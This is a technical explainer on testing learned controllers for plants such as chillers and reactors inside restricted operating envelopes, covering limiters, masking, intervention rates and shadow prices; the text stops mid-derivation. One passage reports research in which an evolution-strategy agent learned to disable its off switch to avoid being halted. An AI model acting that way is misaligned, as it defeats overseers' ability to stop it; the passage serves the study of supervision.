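# Restricted operating envelopes that change the AI strategy being tested

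## What is a restricted operating envelope, and why try an AI controller inside one?

An operating envelope is the set of control actions a controller may take and plant states it may bring about. The "plant" is whatever is being controlled, such as a power station, a chemical reactor, an aircraft or a building's air conditioning. The controller reads the plant's sensors and then sets valves, motor speeds or temperatures within the limits of the envelope. When a company replaces an old controller with one based on machine learning, its engineers usually first run the new controller in a narrower envelope, then widen it if the results are good.

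In an office building's cooling system, a chiller in the basement cools water, pumps send it round the building, and a cooling tower on the roof gets rid of the heat. Every few minutes the controller picks a setpoint (a target value) for the temperature of the water leaving the chiller. Water freezes at 0 °C and ice can split the chiller's tubes, so there is a *physical limit* a little above zero. A physical limit is a bound beyond which equipment, product or people come to harm. If the operators have never run the water colder than 6 °C, although the chiller could safely go down to 3 °C, then 6 °C is a *customary limit*. A customary limit is set by habit, caution or past practice, and may lie well inside the physical one. In a real plant the two can be hard to tell apart, since whoever inherits the figure may not know whether somebody once had a reason for it.

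*Authority* is how far a controller may move the plant without being overridden. Only physical limits constrain a controller with *full authority*. A *restricted trial* is a live test that keeps the controller inside a narrower envelope than full authority would allow. A *limiter* is the device that enforces this envelope by altering, blocking or replacing any controller action that would leave it. Engineers also call limiters safety filters, shields or run-time assurance.

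A *policy* is the rule by which a controller chooses an action in each state. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. A *strategy* is the pattern of behaviour that the policy produces. In the office building, the policy might set the water to 3 °C at three in the morning when electricity is cheap and the forecast is hot. The resulting strategy is to store cold in the building overnight and let the chiller idle through the afternoon, when electricity is expensive.

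Some controllers have both kinds of limit built in. *HOFLON* (2025) describes one for starting up industrial processes and for switching a process from one grade of product to another. Its actions must stay within the hard physical range of the actuators (the valves, motors and heaters that move the plant). They must also keep the system close to combinations of state and action found in the plant's historical data. This second limit protects against unpredictable behaviour, but it is not a physical one. If the operators never ran the plant hot, the limit steers the controller away from running it hot, even where the equipment would allow it.

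### Why engineers start with narrow limits

Staying near past practice makes technical sense because a learned controller predicts what each possible action would do from records of past operation. Luo and colleagues, a team from Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane, had less than a year of records from a chiller plant under its old rule-based controller. Because the rules were fixed, many of the actions in the records never varied. A neural network trained on them often predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone, without using the actions. Its average error looked fine because the actions in the data hardly changed, but it was nearly useless for judging what a different action would do. A controller that relies on such a model may well be wrong about the unfamiliar settings it rates best.

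The other worry is speed. When an AI system acts directly on a plant, problems can escalate before operators notice them, according to *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (the computers that run physical equipment), guidance from a group of national cybersecurity agencies led by the American CISA and the Australian ASD's ACSC. The agencies advise operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, set safe operating bounds, and keep a way back to conventional automation or manual control.

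### The usual order of trials

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing first on dedicated equipment, then on more realistic systems with real control hardware in the loop, and only then on the production plant. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, lays out a similar path and continues it into the live facility with *shadow mode*, in which the AI reads live sensor data and computes actions that nobody carries out. Engineers compare its log with what the existing controller did, which protects against gross faults such as a misread sensor or an absurd command, at no risk to the plant. At the next stage, the AI recommends actions and operators carry out the ones they accept, which protects against errors that the model misses but someone who knows the machinery would spot. At the third stage, the controller acts on its own within narrow limits. These protect against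 errors that got past the earlier checks by capping how far the plant can drift before somebody steps in. At the final stage, the controller has full authority and the customary limits are removed, so the remaining protections are the plant's physical limits, monitoring and the fallback to the old controller.

The early stages are safe because the AI does not act on the plant, but for the same reason they provide little evidence about the consequences of a new strategy. In shadow mode the old controller still runs the plant, so the AI only meets the states that the old strategy produces. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a related set-up called "advisor mode". The researchers replay historical production batches, and the controller computes the action it would recommend at each step. They then estimate the effect of that action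 using the controller's own model of the process. This method has the advantage of using real states, but because the same model produces the advice and estimates its effect, an error in the model can go unnoticed. Only live control tests the strategy on the plant, and that is the stage where the narrow limits apply.

### Google's data centres

The best-known public example of this progression is the cooling of Google's data centres. At the advice stage, Evans and Gao (2016) reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that machine-learning recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40 percent in tests at a live data centre. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised this claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as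 spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that following the advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the system could get similar savings without manual implementation.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based system that takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the system selects those that minimise it while satisfying safety constraints. It sends the chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out. The AI system also discards any action in which it has low confidence. Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the site to its ordinary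 rules, and a breach of the safety constraints triggers an automatic switch to a neutral state.

The engineers also confined the optimisation to what Gamble and Gao call a "narrower operating regime" to prioritise safety and reliability, acknowledging that this would limit energy savings. Energy used per unit of cooling was 12 percent below the historical baseline when autonomous control began and around 30 percent below it some nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the further improvement to the growing amount of data and say the boundaries will expand as the technology matures, "for even greater reductions".

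The 30 percent figure measures the system's savings inside those boundaries. If one trusts the company's figures, it is good evidence that a restricted controller can beat the old practice. It does not show how much more the controller would have saved with wider limits, and the expectation of greater reductions was a forecast. Gamble and Gao give no figures for the boundaries, so a reader cannot work out how tight they were. The rise from 12 to 30 percent also has more than one possible cause. One operator remarked that the AI had learned to take advantage of winter conditions and produce colder water than normal, and it is unclear from the post whether the comparison corrects for weather. The remark also shows that these boundaries, though narrow, left room for something the site did not ordinarily do. The earlier 40 percent figure came from a different set-up and a different measure, so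 the gap between 40 and 30 does not show how much the limits reduced savings.

There seems to be no public follow-up on what the wider boundaries achieved. Google reports a fleet-wide average power usage effectiveness of 1.09 for 2025, meaning that its data centres used about nine units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every hundred used on computing. That average reflects building design, equipment and climate as well as any AI control, so it cannot isolate the effect of widening the boundaries.

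### Trials that publish their limits

Luo and colleagues based their controller on the data-centre work and disclosed much more about its envelope. At one of their two sites, the controller could set each chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), run up to three chillers and vary the flow of one set of pumps between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute. It had to obey 59 constraints on its actions, which it could satisfy with certainty, and 24 on future sensor readings, which it could only predict. For three months, the team alternated daily between the AI and Trane's rule-based controller, and found that the AI saved about 9 percent of energy at one site and 13 percent at the other.

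They also found that the controller was at times "overly constrained". Facility managers had never had to write their limits as inequalities before, and some of the limits conflicted, occasionally leaving the AI with no permitted action. In other cases, the constraints ruled out actions that the old controller had taken and that the AI would also have taken if allowed. These could hardly have been physical limits, since the plant had already been running beyond them. The team worked with Trane to relax them, but could not measure the effect because the trials were short and the weather kept varying. For the same reason, they report no separate effect for any of their adjustments.

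*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more recent case, a live deployment of reinforcement learning on the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from numerical rewards. The network has two gas-fired units that make heat and electricity together, a boiler and a controllable heat store. During production, the temperature in the middle of a separate buffer tank must stay between 45 and 85 °C. If it leaves that range, the old rule-based controller takes over until the temperature returns. The equipment accepts continuous setpoints, but the deployed controller had only three options for each device. It could turn each gas unit or the boiler off or set it to one of two fixed temperatures, and it could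 charge, discharge or idle the store. Every three minutes it chose one of the 81 resulting combinations.

These limits exist for different reasons. The temperature range keeps operation safe. The two fixed setpoints are customary, carried over from the old rule-based strategy, and Lademann and colleagues state that these setpoints reduce the controller's potential for optimisation. The rule on running time is only partly a technical requirement. To limit wear, the manufacturer asks that the combined heat and power units run for at least three hours *on average*, which allows an occasional shorter run, but the trial required every run to last at least three hours.

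In a 90-day simulation, the learned controller cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over three days on the real network, it did worse than the old rules. It cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.3, and fell short of the target supply temperature by 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1. Lademann and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the mismatch between simulator and plant. The narrow choice of actions does not explain it, because the controller had the same restriction in simulation. The controller also failed to exploit swings in the electricity price, which they blame mainly on the lack of forecasts and the way the reward weighed future gains. The coarse setpoints may have worsened its results in both settings, but the comparison includes no controller with continuous setpoints, so the size of any effect is unknown.

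Public evidence from live plants is thin. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deploying them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) bases its case for commercial cooling on the two field experiments by Luo and colleagues. It leaves out Google's data centres until a public primary source confirms that reinforcement learning was in control there, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to Google's. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* mentions another result, savings of 14 to 21 percent in a production data centre. All of these savings were achieved within whatever limits each trial imposed on its controller.

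A trial inside a restricted envelope does not test a strategy whose advantage depends on operating outside it. In the office building, for example, if a limiter keeps the water at 6 °C or above, the controller can no longer store cold overnight at 3 °C. It runs a weaker version of that plan or a different one, and the month's electricity bill reflects whichever plan it ran.

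## Which strategy runs when limits alter the controller's actions?

When the office building's controller proposes water at 3 °C and the limiter allows nothing below 6 °C, the chiller receives an instruction for 6 °C. The rule that produced the 3 °C proposal is the *proposed policy*. The rule applied to the plant is the *executed policy*, which the controller and limiter produce together and which is the only one a restricted trial measures.

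Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a simple relation between the proposed and executed policies in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. In state s the controller proposes an action a, and the limiter φ turns it into φ(s, a), which the plant receives. If the controller picks its actions at random, the probability that the plant receives a given action is the sum of the probabilities of all the proposals that φ turns into it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, call the proposed policy "virtual" and the executed policy "empirical". Their account is more general because the override can depend on the whole policy as well as on the proposed action, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects or simulates the controller before letting it act.

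Consider a controller that decides how many units of heat to put into a batch of a chemical. Each unit costs 5. A batch that gets at least 2 units sells for 15, and one that gets at least 8 sells for 100, because that much heat drives off an impurity. The equipment can withstand 10 units. With full authority, the controller's best action is to add 8 units, which earns 100 − 40 = 60. But if the operators have never used more than 4 units and the trial adopts that as its limit, the best permitted action is to add 2 units, which earns 15 − 10 = 5. The trial may earn less than 5, depending on how the engineers impose the limit.

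### Ways of imposing a limit

The simplest method is clipping, which gives the plant 4 units whenever the controller proposes more. The batch sells for 15 and the heat costs 20, so the plant loses 5, which is worse than leaving the batch cold. The loss occurs because the batch gets only half the heat that the expensive grade needs and so doesn't sell at the higher price. A controller with a frozen policy will repeat this loss on every batch.

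When a limit applies to several actions together, engineers often replace a forbidden combination with the nearest permitted one. Suppose two pumps may together move at most 10 units of water, and the controller proposes 8 for one and 6 for the other. The nearest permitted pair is 6 and 4, which keeps the first pump running harder than the second, whereas clipping each pump at 5 would remove that difference. For a single action with a maximum, the two methods give the same result. Both choose the nearest permitted value regardless of profit, so with a maximum of 4 units of heat, a proposal of 8 becomes 4 even if 2 would earn more.

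*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) examines how replacing forbidden actions with the nearest permitted ones affects a controller that keeps learning. Many different forbidden proposals become the same permitted action, which the paper calls *action aliasing*. In the batch example, proposals of 5, 8 and 10 all reach the plant as 4 and all lose 5. Many learning algorithms improve by following the slope of their estimated results, and there is no slope to follow between 5 and 10. In an illustration with a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), the learner's proposals were still outside the permitted set after 50 updates, and replacing them with the nearest permitted action would not have given the best permitted action. Engineers can instead build the limiter into the policy, so that the slope calculation passes through it.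 This does not solve the problem by itself, because the calculation loses the part of the slope at right angles to the boundary.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable result is the same in both arrangements, so the difficulty is in reaching it. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the batch example, a strong enough penalty would bring the proposal down from 8 to 4, and from there the ordinary slope would lead it to 2. The controller would then earn 5, but its proposals would no longer show that it had favoured 8.

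Engineers can also remove forbidden options before the controller chooses. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this *action masking*. The plant receives exactly what the controller chose, but the controller has fewer options. The Darmstadt heating controller's 81 combinations were a restricted set of this kind. If the batch controller scores every option and takes the best one still allowed, it will choose 2 units and earn 5 without retraining.

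Masking works less well for a controller that chooses at random according to trained probabilities. Suppose it gave 98 percent to 8 units, 1 percent to 4 and 1 percent to 2. Masking removes the 8 and rescales the other two to 50 percent each, which gives an average profit of zero. Training had not made those leftover probabilities a sensible guide to choosing between 4 and 2. In plans with several steps, the score of a permitted action may also depend on a forbidden one being available later. A controller might pay to preheat a batch for a finishing step that the limit rules out.

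With a backup controller, the executed action may not resemble the proposed one. The old rules in Darmstadt were such a backup. If the old controller in the batch example always uses 3 units, the profit after a handover is zero, whether the new controller had proposed 5 or 10. The trial then measures a mixture of two controllers, and the new one must resume from whatever state the old one leaves. A learner can adapt to this if its training includes the handovers.

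The choice of replacement also affects what a learner experiences. Nearest-action replacement concentrates its experience at the boundary, and a fixed backup concentrates it on the backup's actions. Replacing forbidden proposals with random permitted ones spreads the experience more widely. In the batch example, random replacement would eventually put 2 units into a batch, which clipping a constant proposal of 8 would never do. On a simulated drone-stabilisation task, Krasowski and colleagues found that random replacement did better on average than either nearest-action replacement or masking, across five learning algorithms with ten runs each. All three methods were tested under a limiter, so the result does not show how any of them compares with a strategy that needed wider limits.

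A human veto also formally replaces the controller's action, since the plant either receives the operator's alternative or stays as it was. If a refusal leaves the batch cold, the profit is zero. Unlike an automatic limiter, an operator may refuse 8 units on Monday and accept them on Friday after talking to a colleague. A controller that learns during the trial can therefore adapt to the operator's habits as well as to the plant.

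Finally, engineers can retrain the controller under the limits. The plant then mostly receives the actions the new policy proposes, but that policy may differ greatly from the old one. In the batch example, successful retraining changes the proposal from 8 to 2 and raises the profit from −5 to 5.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested retraining on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The limiter kept the quadrotor within bounds 5 percent smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking was impossible. Out of a maximum of 250, a controller trained without the limiter scored 222.1 with the limiter off and 200.2 with it on. A controller trained with the limiter scored 214.1 with it on but only 31.2 with it off, because it had come to depend on the limiter's corrections.

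The gain from 200.2 to 214.1 is no larger than the spread in the scores, which was 14 to 17 points. Retraining also added safe starting positions and penalties for corrections, so the gain can't be attributed to the limiter alone. On a real drone, with a maximum score of 375, the gap was wider. The controller trained without the limiter scored 263.5 when flown with it, and the best of those trained with it scored 316.1. However, a controller trained without the limiter but with a penalty for crossing the bounds reached 311.7. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require training with the limiter, as long as the controller learned where the bounds were.

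### Whether a learner adapts to the limiter

Some controllers go on learning during a trial, and Langlois and Everitt show that their response to a limiter depends on the learning algorithm. One widely used algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. It adjusts these estimates until they satisfy a condition known as *Bellman optimality*:

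Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards and E is an average over the possible next states s′. The maximum runs over all actions a′ in the next state.

The limiter does not appear in this equation. In Langlois and Everitt's version, the learner credits each reward to the action the plant received, so its estimate for 4 units of heat reflects what happens when the plant receives 4 units. When it values the next state, it assumes it can take the best action there, even if the limiter forbids that action. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy satisfies the condition exactly when it is optimal for the same plant without a limiter. The learner therefore ends up proposing actions as if no limiter existed.

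Algorithms that directly maximise reward adapt to the limiter. An evolution strategy, for example, tries many variants of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward. That total includes the effect of every override, so the winning policy is the one that does best with the limiter in place. One version of the Sarsa algorithm adapts only partly, because it accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores the one at the current step.

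Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable an off switch to prevent a supervisor from halting it. Q-learning left the switch alone, and an evolution strategy learned to disable it. In another, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning drank the whisky, and the evolution strategy avoided it. An algorithm that ignores interference with its actions is easier to supervise, but it also ignores damage to its own ability to act.

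The Q-learning result requires every action to reach the plant infinitely often in every state, but under a hard limit the forbidden actions never reach it. Suppose a simulator has taught the batch controller that 8 units are worth 60. In the live trial the controller proposes 8, the plant receives 4, and the learner records a loss of 5 against the action 4. The entry for 8 stays at 60, so the controller proposes 8 again and loses 5 on every batch. If the controller instead starts the trial with every entry at zero and tries the permitted actions, it settles on 2 and never learns that 8 is better. Its proposals in the forbidden range therefore depend on the values it learned or was given before the trial.

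Engineers can change this behaviour by changing what they record. If the learner credits each reward to the action it *proposed*, it treats the limiter as part of the plant. The loss of 5 then counts against 8, and Q-learning moves to 2. Langlois and Everitt note that this works when the override depends only on the current state and what the policy would do there. Masking leads to a similar adaptation in the version Krasowski and colleagues describe, because the learner values the next state by its best *permitted* action.

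The two kinds of learner leave different records. If the controller ignores the limiter, its log of proposals may still show the 8-unit plan, while the accounts show a loss of 5 per batch. If it adapts to the limiter, the 8-unit plan disappears from the log and the accounts show a profit of 5. Nobody could predict the profit of 60 from either set of accounts.

### A guarantee that customary limits do not meet

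Oh and colleagues prove that one kind of limiter does not reduce performance, although many researchers assume that every limiter does. They begin with a set of failure states that the plant must never enter. The *largest safe set* contains every state from which some policy can, with certainty, keep the plant out of failure forever. A car ten metres from a wall is in this set if it is rolling slowly towards the wall, but not if it is approaching at motorway speed, even though it has not hit anything yet.

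A *perfect* limiter follows two rules:

1. Whatever the controller proposes, the executed action keeps the plant inside the largest safe set.
2. If the proposed action would have kept the plant inside that set anyway, the limiter passes it on unchanged.

The theorem assumes that such a limiter exists, that every training run starts inside the largest safe set, and that the rewards are bounded. The plant, the rewards and the limiter must also stay the same over time. Under these conditions, the plant never leaves the safe set during training. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the limiter in place, if its usual requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold. If the learned policy comes within a small amount ε of the best result possible under the limiter, the executed policy comes within ε of the best safe policy.

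The last part follows from the two rules. The first ensures that the limiter outputs only safe actions, and the second ensures that the controller can get any safe action by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal and passing it through the limiter is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action. This holds in every state, so the two problems have the same optimal value. In the batch example, with the limit set at the 10 units the equipment can withstand, a perfect limiter would not change the proposal of 8, and the controller would earn its 60.

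The learner in Oh and colleagues' account adapts to the limiter, while Langlois and Everitt's Q-learner ignores it, because the two learners' records differ. Oh and colleagues' learner credits rewards to its proposed actions and treats the limiter as part of the plant. Their theorem does not remove the difficulty that Markgraf and colleagues describe, because it concerns the result a successful learner eventually reaches, and a learner stuck on a flat slope may never get there. The theorem also requires the same limiter to stay in place after training.

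Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two driving tasks, using limiters that approximate the perfect one. One limiter checked each proposal by simulating whether the car could still stop safely afterwards. The car had no safety violations in five runs of each task, and its final scores matched or exceeded those of two standard learning methods. This is encouraging, but the standard methods may not have found the best safe policy either, so matching them does not rule out that the limiter lowered performance.

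A customary envelope breaks the second rule, because the limiter changes a proposal of 8 units of heat to 4 even though 8 would not harm the equipment. The proof still works with the envelope in place of the largest safe set, as long as the controller always has a permitted action that keeps the plant inside. But it then shows only that the learner can match the best policy *within the envelope*. That policy earns 5, while the best safe policy earns 60, and the theorem does not give the size of this difference. Even this weaker conclusion would have failed at times on Luo and colleagues' chiller plant, because some of the limits conflicted.

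Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive set can reduce performance, and they recommend the most permissive limiter available. In practice, even a limiter designed purely for safety will usually be stricter than the perfect one. Krasowski and colleagues explain that a limiter that guarantees safety must reject any action it cannot verify, including some that are safe. This does not reduce performance if the best strategy never needs the rejected actions. If it does need them, small adjustments to the limit may not reveal the loss. Raising the batch limit from 4 units to 5 gains nothing (economists would say its *shadow price* is zero), but raising it to 8 gains 55.

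### What the intervention rate measures

A natural check on a restricted trial is to count how often the limiter intervened. Krasowski and colleagues define the *intervention rate* as the share of steps in which the limiter altered the action, and report that a lower rate often went with a higher reward. However, a rate of 1 percent does not establish that the controller ran 99 percent of its strategy.

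In a hypothetical reactor run of 100 decisions, the controller first proposes a short burst of heat above the customary limit to activate a catalyst. With an active catalyst, each of the remaining 99 decisions would earn 10. The limiter blocks the burst, so the catalyst stays inactive. The best available settings are now well inside the envelope, and each decision earns 1. The controller proposes those settings, and the limiter never acts again. The intervention rate is 1 percent, but the run earns 99 instead of 990.

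The limiter passed 99 of the controller's 100 proposals unchanged, but those 99 were responses to a plant with an inactive catalyst, a situation the controller would never have faced with full authority. The single override changed every state that followed, so the same policy produced an entirely different strategy.

Even when limits rarely override the controller, a long run is likely to contain at least one override. If each decision had an independent 1 percent chance of being overridden, about 63 percent of runs with 100 decisions would contain at least one override (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so about 94 percent of its days would contain one. Most of these overrides might be harmless, but the rate alone is not enough to tell which ones are.

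The link between low rates and high rewards in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments also comes from particular tasks, chiefly holding a simulated drone steady at a target point. Markgraf and colleagues remark that performance and safety are well aligned in a similar balancing task because the target state is itself safe. A controller that does such a task well has little need to approach the limits, but a strategy whose advantage lies beyond them would have to.

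A high intervention rate can also be misleading, because the size and timing of the overrides matter more than their number. If the controller proposes 4.1 units of heat for every batch and the limiter trims each proposal to 4, the intervention rate is 100 percent, but the only effect is slightly lower heating costs.

The intervention rate also depends on the type of limiter. Under masking, the controller can only choose permitted actions, so there are no alterations to count. Krasowski and colleagues instead compared the size of the permitted set during a run with its size when the system is at rest. Retraining also lowers the rate, particularly if training penalizes corrections. A batch controller that has learned to propose 2 units has an intervention rate of zero and earns 5 per batch, and its log contains no sign of the plan that would have earned 60.

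## When do limits change the best strategy instead of only weakening it?

Suppose a pump that moves x cubic metres of water a minute earns its owner 12x − x² euros an hour. The best flow is 6, which earns 36. If the operators cap the flow at 4, the best permitted flow is 4, which earns 32. The pump does the same thing as it would with full authority, but at a lower flow. The batch controller lost far more under its limit of 4 units of heat, because it had to switch from the expensive grade to the cheap one.

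Let v(L) be the *best attainable value*, the highest average result any policy can achieve under limit L. Widening a limit never lowers v(L), because a controller can leave the extra room unused. A learner that searches badly may still do worse with more room. The slope of v(L) is the limit's *shadow price*, the gain per unit from relaxing the limit slightly.

If the pump's cap is 7, the controller never reaches it. Near that cap, v(L) is flat, so the shadow price is zero, and the controller follows the same strategy in a trial as it would with full authority.

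When the cap is below 6, the limit is active and the best flow changes smoothly with it. Here v(L) = 12L − L² and the shadow price is 12 − 2L, which is 4 euros per cubic metre at a cap of 4 and falls steadily to zero as the cap approaches 6. Trials at caps of 4 and 5 therefore test weaker and stronger versions of the same strategy.

In the batch example, the limit excludes a separate region where a different kind of strategy becomes best. v(L) is a step function, equal to 0 for limits below 2 units of heat, 5 from 2 up to 8, and 60 from 8 onwards. Raising the limit between these steps changes nothing, but at 8 the best strategy changes completely.

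The shadow price is therefore zero for both the pump capped at 7 and the batch capped at 4, but only the batch would gain from a wider limit.

### Where the shadow price bounds the gain

For the pump, the shadow price is useful well beyond the next small step. At a cap of 4 it predicts that raising the cap to 6 will add at most 2 × 4 = 8 euros, and the true gain is 4. The prediction errs on the high side because v(L) is *concave*: its slope only ever falls as L grows, so the curve never rises above its tangent. In symbols, if λ is the shadow price at L, then

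v(L + Δ) ≤ v(L) + λΔ

An engineer who knew that v was concave could measure λ inside the trial and use it to calculate an upper bound on the gain from any wider limit. If λ were zero, the bound would be zero, and there would be no reason to widen the limit.

Constrained Markov decision processes are an important class of problems with this property. A *Markov decision process* is a model of control in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the *constrained* version, the controller maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of some quantity, such as fuel use or wear, within a limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the highest attainable expected reward is a concave function of that limit. This isn't obvious, because the reward and the limited quantities are not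 concave functions of the policy, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out.

The proof mixes two policies, one that is best under a small budget and one that is best under a large budget. Each policy has a record of the share of time it spends in every combination of state and action, with later times counting for less. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. Paternain and colleagues use the fact that any average of two such records is itself the record of some policy. Averaging the two records half and half therefore gives a third policy with exactly the average reward and cost. The best policy for the budget halfway between must do at least as well as this third policy, so the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget. A plant owner could get the same effect by tossing a coin before each run to choose between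 the two original policies.

The shadow price λ can replace the budget altogether if the rewards are also bounded and some policy meets every requirement with room to spare. Suppose the owner removes the budget and instead subtracts λ from the controller's total reward for each unit of cost. The best achievable total, plus λ times the budget, then equals the original best value.

Suppose the plant in the batch example must use at most 4 units of heat per batch *on average*. The best plan is to put 8 units into every second batch and leave the others cold, which earns 30 per batch, compared with 5 under the hard limit. Each extra unit in the average limit lets the plant heat another eighth of its batches, and each heated batch earns 60, so the shadow price is 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5. Raising the limit from 4 to 8 should then add at most 4 × 7.5 = 30 per batch. It adds exactly 30, because earnings now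 rise in a straight line with the limit instead of in steps.

Many plant controllers always choose the same action in the same state. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) develops a version of the concavity argument for such controllers in plants with continuous states and actions. Roughly, small differences in the state can take the place of random choices between actions.

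### Why a hard limit can break the bound

Most operating envelopes are hard limits that apply at every moment, not budgets on an average. If a vessel fails at a certain pressure, the operators can't make up for exceeding it on Monday by running gently on Tuesday. The mixing argument fails under a hard limit because a mixture can meet the limit on average while some of its batches exceed it. For example, a mixture of a policy that uses 2 units of heat and one that uses 8 may average less than 6, but a hard limit of 6 forbids it because some batches still receive 8.

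It is possible to write a hard limit as a budget. Charge one unit of cost for every batch that receives more than 4 units of heat, and set the budget to zero. The theorem then applies, but to the *share* of batches that may exceed the limit, and no longer to the position of the limit. If a share p of the batches may exceed it, the best average profit is 5 + 55p. The shadow price of these exceptions is 55, which is exactly the gain hidden beyond the limit. However, nobody can measure that price without running some batches beyond the limit. (At a budget of exactly zero, the theorem also stops guaranteeing a finite price, since no policy can exceed the limit less often than never. In this example the price happens to be finite.)

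A shadow price measured inside the envelope doesn't bound the gain from a wider one when a hard limit keeps the system from reaching a threshold. The threshold might be a temperature at which a reaction takes off, a purity at which a product sells as a better grade, or a speed at which an aircraft can fly a manoeuvre. A hard limit or a threshold alone does not break the bound. The pump has a hard cap, but the shadow price still bounds the gain because the pump's earnings rise smoothly and flatten out. The bound also holds for the batch plant, which has a threshold but only an average heat budget.

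### One limit can change every other setting

A limit on one variable can also change the right value of variables that nobody has restricted. Consider a drying line with a belt speed x and a heater setting y. Its hourly loss, compared with perfect operation, is

(10 − x)² + (y − x)²

The first term is lost production from a slow belt. The second is product spoiled when the heater setting doesn't match the belt speed, since a faster belt needs a hotter heater. With full authority the best settings are x = 10 and y = 10, and the loss is zero. If the operators cap the belt at 4, the best heater setting also falls to 4, even though the heater has no limit, and the loss is 36. An engineer who kept the heater at 10, its best setting under full authority, would scorch the product and double the loss to 72.

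The opposite error is also possible. A restricted trial would correctly show that a heater setting of 4 is best under the limit. If the engineers later let the belt run at 10 but kept the heater at 4, the line would lose 36 an hour, as much as it lost under the limit.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a general account of this effect in 1956, in their *theory of the second best*. At an unrestricted optimum, each variable satisfies the condition that no small change in it brings a gain. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents one of these conditions from holding, it is generally no longer best to satisfy the others. They had taxes, tariffs and monopolies in mind, but the argument is about optimisation. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and shows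 that it extends to many other domains.

The theory also gives a reason not to judge each limit separately. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, says the theory's main lesson is that the effect of any one policy change depends on its context. On the drying line, suppose that both the belt and the heater are capped at 4. Raising only the heater's cap to 10 gains nothing, because a slow belt doesn't need more heat. Raising only the belt's cap cuts the loss from 36 to 18, with the belt at 7 and the heater still at 4. Raising the heater's cap as well then removes the remaining 18. The same change to the heater's cap therefore removes either none or half of the original loss, depending on the belt's cap.

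Economists disagree about how far to push this. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when planners lack the information to find even the second-best optimum, following the first-best rules one at a time is the right policy under quite general conditions. Lipsey's paper is a rebuttal. The first-best rules certainly still hold in some cases. *Separability and public finance* (Gauthier and Laroque, 2009) identifies conditions for this, which depend on the problem dividing into parts that don't interact in the relevant way. If the loss on the drying line were (10 − x)² + (y − 7)², the best heater setting would be 7 whatever the belt setting, and a restricted trial could find it.

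A lesson worded as a relationship may carry over to wider limits even when none of the trial's individual settings do. For example, "match the heater to the belt" holds at every belt speed, even though "set the heater to 10" fails when the belt slows down. But Lipsey and Lancaster's result shows that a more complicated constraint can disrupt relationships too.

### A reactor with two ways of running

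A continuously stirred tank reactor has a threshold that comes from its physics, unlike the batch example, where it came from a made-up price list. Liquid containing a chemical A flows into the tank, where A turns into a product and releases heat, and the mixture flows out at the same rate. Coolant in a jacket around the tank removes heat. The parameters below come from a standard textbook by Seborg, Edgar, Mellichamp and Doyle, as reproduced in the teaching notebook *Exothermic Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor*.

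The tank holds 100 litres and receives 100 litres a minute of feed, which contains 1 mole of A per litre and arrives at 350 K (77 °C). The reaction releases 50,000 joules per mole. The jacket removes 50,000 joules a minute for each degree by which the tank is hotter than the coolant, and warming a litre of liquid by one degree takes 239 joules. The reaction rate constant, per minute, depends on the tank temperature T:

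k = 7.2 × 10¹⁰ · e^(−8750/T)

Since the feed replaces the contents of the tank once a minute, the *conversion* X, the fraction of A that reacts, settles at k/(1 + k). Complete conversion would release 5 million joules a minute, enough to hold the tank 100 degrees above the coolant if the jacket removed all of it. Dividing the heat balance by 50,000 gives

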